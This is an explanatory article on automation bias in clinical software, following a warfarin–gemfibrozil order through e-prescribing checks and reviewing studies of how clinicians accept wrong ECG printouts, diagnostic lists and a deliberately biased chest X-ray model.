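# Automation bias in clinical decision support and electronic prescribing

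## What are decision support, electronic prescribing and automation bias?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor, pharmacist or nurse advice, warnings or interpretations about a particular patient. Some programs interpret electrocardiograms and others suggest diagnoses. Clinicians now also ask questions of large language models such as ChatGPT, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in prose. Most clinicians encounter decision support every day in electronic prescribing, in which the prescriber enters drug orders in a computer system that may check the orders and fill in parts of them.

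All of this software is sometimes wrong. Automation bias is relying on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself, and so repeating the computer's errors. A clinician can do this by following bad advice or by assuming that nothing is wrong because the software gave no warning.

### One prescription, from doctor to nurse

In an invented example, a woman takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. Her hospital doctor wants to add gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats but also strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to serious bleeding.

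The doctor starts typing the drug's name and chooses it from a pick list, a menu of drugs, doses or patients. The software then suggests a dose, route and frequency, according to *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the US patient safety website PSNet. These default values stand unless the doctor changes them. For a common condition or procedure, the doctor could instead open an order set, a prepared bundle of orders, often with some already selected.

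The software then checks the new order against the patient's recorded allergies and other drugs, and sometimes against her laboratory results. One example in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance of January 2026 is a flag for low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug. If the software finds a problem, it shows an alert, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert by dismissing it and continuing.

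The order now goes to a pharmacist. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) reports that pharmacists in US hospitals review nearly every order before anyone gives the drug. They check the dose, route and duration against the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines. Emergencies are the main exception. Practice in Helsinki was looser at the time. Pharmacists in some units reviewed certain high-risk orders afterwards, on weekdays, and a nurse could give the drug first. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* (2025) describes a hospital where a program screens each order and a reviewing pharmacist separates true alerts from false ones before the order reaches the ward. Pharmacy systems also have their own interaction alerts, but where these use the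 same data as the doctor's screen, the pharmacist's check is less independent than it looks.

Many wards keep their drugs in an automated cabinet, which releases a medicine to the nurse once there is a verified order for it. Nurses can bypass this check for urgent needs such as antidotes. In barcode medication administration, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label at the bedside, and the software compares both with the order. In some hospitals the scan also sets the infusion pump to the ordered rate. A nurse in a hurry may use a workaround, a departure from the system's intended use, such as scanning a spare copy of the wristband kept at the desk.

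Shermock and colleagues point out that the scan relies on a correct order. If neither the doctor nor the pharmacist catches the mistaken gemfibrozil order, the patient, drug and dose will still match it when they are scanned at the bedside.

### How an alert arises

*Detection of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions for Outpatients across Hospitals* (Yeh, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) describes a system at a teaching hospital in Taipei in enough detail to follow an alert from start to finish. The system reads the smart card that patients in Taiwan carry, which records up to 60 prescribed drugs.

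The hospital and the national insurer use different drug codes, so the software first translates both into an international classification, in which warfarin is B01AA03 and gemfibrozil is C10AB04. Its knowledge base is a table of 360 drug pairs that the hospital's pharmacy committee drew up from commercial reference works and clinicians' suggestions. Each pair has a severity level. "Severe" means that doctors should avoid the combination, "moderate" that they should avoid it unless the benefit outweighs the risk, and "mild" that they should reduce the risk, for example by changing the dose. The table has 94 severe pairs, 262 moderate ones and only four mild ones, because the committee left out most mild interactions to limit the number of alerts.

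The rule counts a drug as current if its prescription date plus the number of days supplied is today or later. The software pairs every current drug with every new one and looks up each pair in the table, in either order, so five current drugs and three new ones require fifteen look-ups. If a pair is in the table, the software opens a window showing the interaction's severity, mechanism and time to onset, along with a suggestion. The doctor then revises the prescription or gives a reason for ignoring the alert. The table lists gemfibrozil with warfarin as a severe interaction.

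A dose alert is simpler. The software compares the ordered dose with a stored limit, and more elaborate versions adjust that limit for old age or poor kidney function.

The Taipei rule uses no information about the patient except a list of drugs and dates. In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) observe that most systems issue alerts based on the pair of drugs alone. This is a main source of false alerts, which are warnings about safe orders. Potassium tablets and a potassium-sparing diuretic both raise the level of potassium in the blood, so the pair belongs in any table of interactions. Whether it endangers a given patient depends on the doses and on the patient's potassium level, which the hospital has usually measured. A patient whose potassium is low may need the tablets. Chou and colleagues therefore wrote rules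 that use such data to sort cases into "avoid", "usually avoid" or "no special precautions".

The dates also cause false alerts, because a drug that a patient stopped taking last week stays on the record until the supply would have run out. The Taipei window listed "the patient did not take the medication" as a preset reason for ignoring an alert.

A missed alert, the absence of a warning about a dangerous order, needs only one gap in the chain:

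- **The pair is not in the knowledge base.** Flecainide with propafenone, two drugs for irregular heartbeat, is among the pairs that *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* lists as absent from the interaction section of the British National Formulary, a standard reference for UK prescribers.
- **The pair is there, but with a low severity.** Three databases grade many of the same anticoagulant pairs differently, as *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) shows. A hospital that interrupts doctors only for the top level would get a warning from one database and silence from another.
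- **The drug or allergy is not in the record in usable form.** Another clinic may never have entered the drug. An allergy typed as free text is hard for software to check, according to *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*, and *Categorization of adverse drug reactions in electronic health records* adds that checks for related drugs work only if someone has coded the culprit correctly.

Designers can trade one kind of failure for the other, but rarely get rid of both. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 orders are dangerous, and that the software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and stays silent on 90% of the safe ones. It will produce 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so only one alert in twelve deserves action. Prescribers pay less attention to alerts after seeing many false or unimportant ones, which is called alert fatigue. The software raises no alert on the other 892 orders, and 891 of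 them are safe. Prescribers therefore learn, correctly, that an order without an alert is almost always safe, but those who rely on this will sign the one dangerous order that the software missed.

### Automation bias, commission and omission

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how people use automated aids in the cockpit and in flight simulations, defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Medical researchers took up the term after noticing that doctors sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a computer's wrong one. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) applied it to prescribing by British general practitioners.

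Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. For example, a patient with low potassium needs potassium tablets, but the software warns against combining them with her diuretic, and the doctor cancels them without looking at the blood result. This is a commission error even though it leaves out a drug, because the doctor acted on the warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose another hospital prescribed a patient's warfarin, and the referral letter mentions it but nobody entered it in the coded medication list. When the doctor orders gemfibrozil, no interaction alert appears, and the doctor signs without opening the letter.

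In both cases, the doctor had access to information that would have exposed the error but skipped verification, which means checking the system's output against an independent source such as a drug reference or the patient's record.

Writers on patient safety also use "commission" and "omission" in an older sense unrelated to computers. PSNet, for example, counts an excessive dose as an error of commission and a forgotten order for preventive treatment as an error of omission. The FDA uses the terms as the automation literature does, and automation bias affects which software it regulates. US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of its advice for themselves. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails this condition, because automation bias grows when the user has no time to consider anything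 else.

### How to tell it from other errors

A doctor who agrees with wrong advice from a computer might have made the same mistake without it. To find out, researchers can ask for the doctor's answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. Each case then falls into one of four groups, shown here with invented numbers for 100 cases.

| Before advice | After advice | Cases | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
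| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | The advice did not help, or was wrong as well |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | The advice corrected an error |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Negative consultation: the clinician gave up a right answer |
| Right | Right | 50 | The clinician kept a right answer |

Counting every case where a clinician agrees with wrong advice combines the first row with the third. The third row alone is much better evidence of automation bias, because the first answer shows that the clinician could solve the case unaided, and the advice is the obvious thing that changed between the two answers. Goddard therefore measured automation bias by switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

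The table also shows how an average can hide harm. Accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, a net gain equal to the second row minus the third, which doesn't show that five right answers became wrong. The choice of denominator matters as much. Those five cases are 5% of the total, but if the system was wrong in only 20 cases, and the clinicians began with the right answer in 10 of those, then they switched to a wrong answer in half of the cases where wrong advice could have changed a right one.

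The method has weaknesses. People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without a computer. Committing to an answer first, which clinicians do not have to do in ordinary practice, may also make them stick to it, so the count could be too low. A switch does not prove carelessness either, because a doctor who defers to a system with a better record than his own will do better overall but still change some right answers to wrong ones. The method also works poorly for missing alerts, since they give the clinician nothing to respond to.

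For omission errors, a comparison without software works better. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had the same people prescribe with correct alerts, faulty alerts and no alerts. The errors people make without alerts show what they miss on their own. Only the additional errors they make with faulty alerts count as automation bias.

This comparison also addresses the most common rival explanation, a gap in the doctor's knowledge. A doctor who has never heard that gemfibrozil interacts with warfarin may order both on paper, without any software involved. The two causes can combine. A doctor who is unsure about a drug might look it up when working without decision support, but skip that step when expecting the software to catch mistakes. The knowledge gap was already there, but relying on the software kept the doctor from filling it.

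A slip is a different kind of error, in which the doctor knows the right dose and intends to order it but selects the line below it in the menu. The psychologist James Reason distinguished such failures of execution from failures of knowledge in 1990. Lyell and colleagues separately counted errors that their faulty alerts had not prompted, most of them mistakes in copying out the order. Errors involving default values are harder to classify, because when a wrong dose filled in by the software goes through unchanged, the record looks the same whether the doctor trusted it or never saw it.

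## Do doctors correct an electrocardiogram machine that is wrong?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs. A normal heartbeat appears as a small bump, called the P wave, when the signal crosses the upper chambers, then a tall spike when it reaches the lower ones. Doctors use the shape and spacing of these waves to recognise disturbed rhythms, blocked conduction, heart muscle that is short of blood (ischaemia) and muscle that has died (infarction). Almost all modern machines also have software that finds and measures the waves, applies fixed rules and prints a diagnosis, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "inferior infarct", on the same sheet for a doctor to confirm or change.

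The doctor therefore has the tracing needed to check the printed diagnosis, but tracings are difficult to read. In a review of 78 studies, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, residents (doctors in specialist training) read 56% of tracings correctly, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology trainees 75%. Some doctors who leave a wrong printout uncorrected would have misread the tracing anyway.

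### How often the software is wrong

*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) compared one machine's printouts with cardiologists' readings for 526 adults with heart complaints. About 39% of the printouts contained an error. Of the 193 wrong printouts that the team classified, 112 missed an abnormality and 111 reported a false one, so about 30 did both. The machine missed signs of ischaemia in 43 patients and falsely reported them in 31, or about 8% and 6% of everyone tested. It made more errors with patients aged 60 or over (46%) than with younger ones (32%). For one 85-year-old man, it printed "atrial flutter" when the rhythm came from his pacemaker.

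That 39% covers any mistake on the sheet, and narrower counts are much lower. In a 2005 study of 4,297 tracings at NewYork-Presbyterian, 7.8% of the software's rhythm statements needed revision, excluding pacemakers. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) found that 9% of the software's diagnoses of these two conditions were wrong.

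Most of the field evidence concerns atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating. This makes the P waves disappear and the heartbeat irregular. Clots can form and cause a stroke, so many patients take anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting. Atrial flutter is a related rhythm with similar treatment. Harmless extra beats also make the pulse irregular, and they accounted for about half of the false diagnoses that Lindow and colleagues found.

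### Experiments with right and wrong printouts

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti measured the effects of correct and incorrect printouts separately in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003). Thirty internal medicine residents read 23 tracings. According to Lindow and colleagues, the tracings formed two equally difficult sets, and each resident had the printouts for only one set. Two cardiologists decided which printouts were correct.

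| | Residents correct without the printout | Residents correct with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Printout correct | 53% | 68% |
| Printout wrong | 57% | 48% |

Residents working unaided did no worse on the tracings that the software had misread than on the others (first column), so the fall to 48% was not due to harder tracings. Printouts can mislead doctors and still be worth having. A correct printout raised accuracy by 15 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by nine, so average accuracy rises as long as the software is right more than three times in eight. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not.

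The result was starker in an earlier trial, *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995), in which 40 primary care physicians received ten case descriptions with tracings and half also received the computer's report. Those with the report agreed more often with the original clinical diagnosis, especially in two cases where the report included an uncommon diagnosis, and they spent 25% less time on each tracing. But two of the reports named the wrong rhythm, and according to Lindow and colleagues only 24% of the physicians corrected one and 10% corrected the other, or roughly five and two of the about 20 physicians who had the reports.

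The largest experiment found a clear average benefit. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), 892 people, from medical students and nurses to cardiology trainees, read 30 tracings without the computer's interpretation and then the same 30 with it. Accuracy rose by 15.1% and reading time fell by 52 seconds per tracing. Every professional group improved, medical students the most (19.9%) and cardiology trainees the least (10.9%). Since everyone read unaided first, some of the gain in accuracy and speed may come from seeing the tracings a second time. The average also doesn't show whether accuracy fell when the computer was wrong.

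Doctors can also trust the software too little. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted tracings from 180 patients whose true diagnoses were known from other evidence. Their average accuracy was 54% before they saw the computer's report and 62% afterwards. The program alone was right in 76% of cases, so the readers must have rejected a good deal of correct advice.

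### The same reading, a different treatment

All of these experiments scored the doctor's diagnosis. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also asked what the doctor would do next. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a short case and took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout had the same tracing, but some also had a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, and the rest had no computer reading.

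The two groups interpreted the tracing similarly, but 30% of the residents with the false printout recommended revascularisation (reopening or bypassing a blocked heart artery), compared with 10% of those without the printout. Among residents who had themselves diagnosed ischaemia, 54% of those with the printout recommended revascularisation, compared with 25% of those without it.

A plausible explanation is that the printout changed how sure the residents were. Two doctors can both write "ischaemia" when one is fairly doubtful and the other nearly certain, and only the second will send the patient for an invasive procedure. If the printout appears to support the diagnosis, a doubtful doctor may become certain of it without changing what they write.

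The usual measure of automation bias, a count of negative consultations, would miss a resident whose reading stayed the same, even if the printout led that resident to recommend an unnecessary operation. Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies of readings alone underestimate the effect of wrong printouts. But their evidence comes from a single tracing, and their sample of 105 may have been too small to detect a modest effect on the readings.

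### One suggestion or several

Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, tested whether the format of the advice matters. Thirty junior doctors at a hospital in Brno, half training in cardiology and half in other specialties, read 100 tracings three times, four weeks apart. They read them once with no suggestion, once with a single suggested diagnosis that was deliberately wrong for half of the tracings, and once with four diagnoses to choose from, one of which was correct.

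With a single suggestion, both groups accepted nearly 90% of the correct diagnoses. The cardiology trainees also accepted 31% of the wrong ones and the other trainees 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors may accept wrong diagnoses more often on a ward, where most printouts are right and they have less reason for suspicion. But the trainees had no information about the patients, and in practice such information might expose some of the errors.

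The doctors did better when shown four possible diagnoses than when shown one suggestion that was wrong half the time. Novotny and colleagues think a list prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the four-option round always came last, when the doctors had already read every tracing twice. The right answer was also always on the list, so picking at random would have scored 25%, whereas a list from real software may not include the right diagnosis. The result is therefore weak support for showing several options as a remedy.

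Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed what appear to be the same 9,000 readings. They report that a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43% among cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. These falls are much larger than the nine points in Tsai's experiment, but they seem to be measured against a correct suggestion rather than no suggestion. In Novotny and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct reading were only 1.4 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one. Tsai's fall from 57% to 48% gives almost exactly the same ratio, so the two experiments agree better than their headline figures suggest.

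Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Doctors who gave the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion were less confident than those who gave it with a correct one (7.8 against 8.4 out of 10 among the cardiology trainees). The cardiology trainees were more confident than the other doctors even when they made dangerous mistakes. Bond and colleagues found that confidence predicted accuracy less well when the suggestion was wrong.

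### False atrial fibrillation in practice

Lindow and colleagues used patients' records to trace what happened after electrocardiogram software printed a wrong diagnosis. They collected tracings that the software had labelled atrial fibrillation or flutter at all 31 primary care centres in one Swedish region over six months in 2016, taking one per patient. Experts re-read all 988 tracings and judged the software's diagnosis wrong in 89. A much larger share of the flutter diagnoses were false (27 of 80) than of the fibrillation diagnoses (62 of 908).

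The records contained the physician's own reading in 77 of the 89 cases. Physicians corrected the software in 41 cases and accepted its error in 36, or 47%. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, ten went to an emergency department, and one was referred for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal heart rhythm. In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

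None of the twelve had a major bleed, but few would be expected in such a small group. At the rates Lindow and colleagues cite, 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, twelve people would have about one every two or three years. Five of the twelve also had their diagnosis corrected later, at follow-up or by the regional anticoagulation service.

It is hard to say how many of the 36 acceptances were due to automation bias, because nobody knows how these physicians would have read the tracings without a printout. Lindow and colleagues note that several of the errors were difficult to spot. Still, about half of the patients had come for a routine visit and only 3% for palpitations, so in many cases the printout may have been the main reason to consider atrial fibrillation.

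Hospital doctors left fewer errors uncorrected. The other two studies in the table are *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) and *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012).

| Study | Setting | Wrong computer readings | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
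| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 442 of 2,298 tracings (19%) | 92 of 382 patients (24%) |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 217 of 1,057 tracings (21%) | 17 of 217 errors (7.8%) |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 89 of 988 tracings (9%) | 36 of 77 readings (47%) |

Lindow and colleagues attribute the gap to skill, since primary care physicians need very broad knowledge and cannot be expected to be experts at reading tracings. Part of the gap also comes from how corrections were counted. Bae and colleagues counted an error as corrected if a repeat computer reading fixed it, even though a doctor may never have noticed the mistake.

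Despite the better correction rate, the hospital errors affected patients' care. In Bogun and colleagues' study, 39 of the 92 patients whose wrong diagnosis went uncorrected received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart rhythm. Forty-three patients were given a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the misread tracing, a label that can influence a patient's care for years.

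The Swedish study and Bogun's included only tracings that the software had labelled atrial fibrillation, so they could find commission errors but not omission errors, in which doctors overlook fibrillation that the software missed. Bae and colleagues looked for both kinds of software mistake and found 119 tracings with missed fibrillation and 98 with a false diagnosis of it. Doctors therefore had at least as many chances to make omission errors, but there is much less evidence on how often they do.

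### Thirteen years of edits at one hospital

Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the software's printed version of 159,630 reports with the final version at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2023. Physicians had edited 31.3% of the reports. Any difference in the text counted as an edit, whether it was a change of wording or the correction of a missed heart attack.

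Physicians edited 42% of the software's reports in 2011–12 and 18% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software improved, and physicians did edit reports from newer versions less often. But the rate would also have fallen if physicians had come to accept more of what the software printed. If 20% of reports were wrong, physicians who edited 18% may have corrected nearly all of the errors, but if 40% were wrong, they missed more than half.

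The fall was not steady, and its timing doesn't fit the software explanation very well. The rate dropped to 31% in 2013–14, rose to 48% in 2015–16 and was down to 22% by 2019–20. Version 22 of the program produced 88% of the reports in 2015–16 and still 65% in 2019–20. The next version accounted for only 14% of the later reports. Even if physicians had left all of those untouched, they would have edited only about a quarter of the rest, roughly half the earlier rate. So something other than the software probably changed as well. It could equally have been the physicians' trust in the program, the mix of patients or which physicians were reading the electrocardiograms.

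To tell whether the software improved or physicians became more accepting of its readings, cardiologists would need to re-read a random sample of tracings from each year without seeing the printout or the final report. Their readings would show how often the software was wrong and what share of its errors physicians had corrected. Better software should lower the error rate without changing the share corrected, while greater acceptance should lower the share corrected. Researchers could also run old tracings through a single version of the program, or follow individual physicians before and after an upgrade.

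The kinds of edit are just as hard to interpret. When a report contained a term related to ischaemia, physicians deleted it 39.4% of the time (7,290 deletions in 18,499 reports), but they added a missing term only 0.13% of the time (869 additions in 679,947 opportunities). The second denominator is so large because Chiu and colleagues counted each of 14 ischaemia terms separately in every report that lacked it. Most of those patients had no such problem, so there was nothing to add. The gap between the percentages therefore doesn't establish omission error, in which physicians check what the software prints but overlook what it leaves out. Measuring that error would require the number of patients whose ischaemia the software missed, which the edits alone cannot supply.

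Both percentages also leave out the 109,741 reports that nobody edited, in which every printed term stayed. The deletion rate for ischaemia terms across all reports is therefore lower than 39.4%.

The raw counts avoid the problem of denominators, and they still show about eight deletions for every addition. This program could simply report too much ischaemia and miss little. The machine in Kraik and colleagues' study missed ischaemia more often than it falsely reported it. If the Cedars-Sinai software did the same, 869 additions would be far too few, but the two studies used different machines and definitions.

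Physicians at Cedars-Sinai noticed some of the software's omissions. They added "prolonged QT interval", an abnormality in the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, to 2,565 reports. They also added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826, and the number of edited reports with that term rose from 446 to 2,036. A physician can spot a pacemaker the software missed from the visible spikes it often leaves on the tracing or from the patient's history, where it is usually recorded.

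Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36 years. Chiu and colleagues suggest that senior physicians scrutinise the software more closely, but the rate falls again in the most senior group, and an edit isn't necessarily a correction. Eight physicians supplied half of the tracings, 10,000 each, so the habits of one or two of them could have shifted a whole group's figure.

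## Do wrong diagnostic suggestions change clinicians' diagnoses?

Experiments with vignettes can show what a physician would have written without the software, which hospital records like those at Cedars-Sinai cannot. A vignette is a short written description of a patient, often a real one, for whom the researchers know the right diagnosis. Clinicians read it, see a computer's suggestion and give their answer. Researchers have used vignettes to test programs that list diagnoses, models that score how likely a disease is, systems that sort patients into classes and, more recently, chatbots.

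Researchers should compare clinicians who see the advice with similar clinicians who answer the same cases without it, ideally assigning them at random. The early experiments instead compared each clinician's answers before and after the advice, which requires fewer resources.

### Two early experiments

Most early evaluations of diagnostic programs measured how often the program was right on its own. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, instead gave two programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, to 216 people at three US medical centres. A third were faculty internists, a third senior residents and a third final-year students. The user typed in the patient's findings, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diseases. Each participant listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first unaided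 and then with the program.

Participants listed the right diagnosis in 764 cases before using the program and in 879 afterwards. They added it in 232 cases and dropped it in 117.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reported a similar test in 2005, using an online search system instead of a diagnostic program. They asked 44 doctors and 31 senior nurses in Australia eight questions. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design* (Lau, Coiera and colleagues, 2010) lists the questions. They included how best to deliver inhaled medicine to a child during a moderate asthma attack (through a spacer) and whether siblings of a baby who died of sudden infant death syndrome are at higher risk (they are).

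| | Friedman and colleagues | Westbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 39.5% | 29% |
| Right after | 45.4% | 50% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 12.0% | 33% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6.0% | 7% |
| Share of right first answers lost | 15% | About 25% |

The search system looks much better on net gain but worse on the last row of the table. However, four of Westbrook's eight questions had yes-or-no answers, so some of the correct first answers were probably lucky guesses, and it is not careless for a clinician to abandon a guess after reading an article.

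Neither experiment isolates automation bias. A search system supplies documents and the reader draws the conclusion, so a new error may come from misreading a good article. With ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, the list depended on what the user typed, and a poor list could result from a finding the user left out. The counts also don't show how often participants abandoned the right diagnosis because the program hadn't listed it.

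Searching doesn't always help as much as it did in Westbrook's experiment. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* describes a study by McKibbon in which 23 clinicians answered 46 questions, getting 18 right before searching and 19 afterwards. That net gain of one could reflect a single correction or many changes in both directions.

### What a control group adds

In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital into two groups of 11. Both groups read the same 16 vignettes and had two minutes for each to write up to three diagnoses. One group also saw ten diagnoses suggested by an AI system, while the control group did not. In half of the cases, the right diagnosis was not among the ten, so any answer that matched the list was wrong.

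In those cases, 56% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw the list matched it, compared with 40% of the diagnoses from the control group, who never saw it. Doctors often reached the same wrong answers as the AI without seeing its list, so the list accounts for only the difference of 16 percentage points, less than a third of the 56%.

Even the 16-point difference should be treated with some caution. A doctor could copy a wrong diagnosis from the list and still write the right one beside it, so copying a wrong suggestion didn't always mean missing the correct diagnosis. Harada and colleagues also chose this outcome after the trial. Their statistical test treated every diagnosis as independent, although each doctor supplied more than 40, so one or two suggestible doctors could have changed the result considerably.

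### A model with a deliberate bias

A model can also make systematic errors for one kind of patient but not for others. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested what clinicians do with such a model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). According to Malcom and Smith's article for the university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital inpatients. The Hospitalist adds that they came from 13 US states.

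The vignettes described real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, each were as causes. These causes are hard to tell apart and need different treatments.

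Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI. Three other cases came with ratings from a reasonably accurate model, and three with ratings from a model the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.

The study also randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each rating and the other 231 to see only the rating. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the X-ray marking the areas on which the model had based its rating. Clinicians should have been able to spot a biased model from the heatmap, because it could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the thin bones of an elderly patient.

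Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, including a figure from McKnight's Senior Living for the biased model with heatmaps.

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model therefore reduced accuracy to about 62%. Clinicians judged each disease separately, so guessing yes or no would be right about half the time. Measured against that baseline, the biased model removed about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing.

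The control cases, which had no AI, always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected accuracy on the later ones. Order alone can't explain the results, though, because accuracy rose with one model and fell with the other, and both came after the control cases.

The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the loss, but Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. To explain the limited benefit, Jabbour and colleagues point out that nearly 67% of participants did not know an AI model could be systematically biased, so most had no reason to look for signs of bias. They also suggest that participants may have needed more practice with heatmaps, and that pictures may be a poor way to convey a model's reasoning.

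The last reason seems especially important. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but the clinician has to work out why. Someone who sees colour over the ribs has to realise that the model is responding to thin bones, that thin bones indicate age, and that the model may be using age as a substitute for signs of infection. A busy clinician can easily stop at the first step, or take the heatmap as a sign that the model analysed the X-ray thoroughly.

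The failure matters for regulation because the FDA exempts some software on the condition that clinicians can review the basis of its advice. Jabbour's participants had something to review, but it did little to protect them from wrong suggestions.

Later experiments give little reason to expect more from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers a study in Nature Medicine, reports that explanations can also do more harm than good in some situations. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed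 Patient*, a researcher named Xu suggests that this is because experts can test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users may be convinced partly by the explanation itself.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the label

Jabbour's clinicians had to spot the model's errors from the cases alone. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) let physicians detect errors by seeing what happened to each patient. They ran two experiments through Prolific, an online survey platform, with 105 and 118 participants who said they worked as doctors.

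The physicians imagined treating a rare disease, the invented "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, and the physicians had no other information about them. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each class, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

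The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating for both classes was 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Patients treated: high / low sensitivity | Effectiveness rating: high / low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
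| First experiment | 89% / 56% | 70 / 51 | 50 |
| Second experiment | 78% / 37% | 68 / 47 | 0 |

Physicians treated far more of the patients labeled "high sensitivity" and, after 60 outcomes, still thought the drug worked better for those patients. Following the labels was reasonable at first, when physicians had no other information. Their final ratings are therefore better evidence than their early treatment choices that they relied on the labels instead of weighing the results themselves.

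The first experiment also shows how acting on a false label can produce results that seem to support it. Physicians withheld an effective drug from nearly half of the "low sensitivity" patients. At the programmed recovery rates, about 48% of that class would have recovered, compared with 65% of the other. A physician who remembered only each class's overall recovery rate would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare the two classes separately among treated and untreated patients.

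Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence, but the first experiment gave them little of it. A typical physician treated about 27 patients in one class and 17 in the other. With groups that small, observed recovery rates can easily differ by 14 points by chance even when the true rates are equal, and the gap between the average ratings was only 19 points. A physician who began with some trust in the labels had no strong reason to stop trusting them. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been sensible when the disease was unfamiliar. The rating for the "low sensitivity" class was also almost exactly correct.

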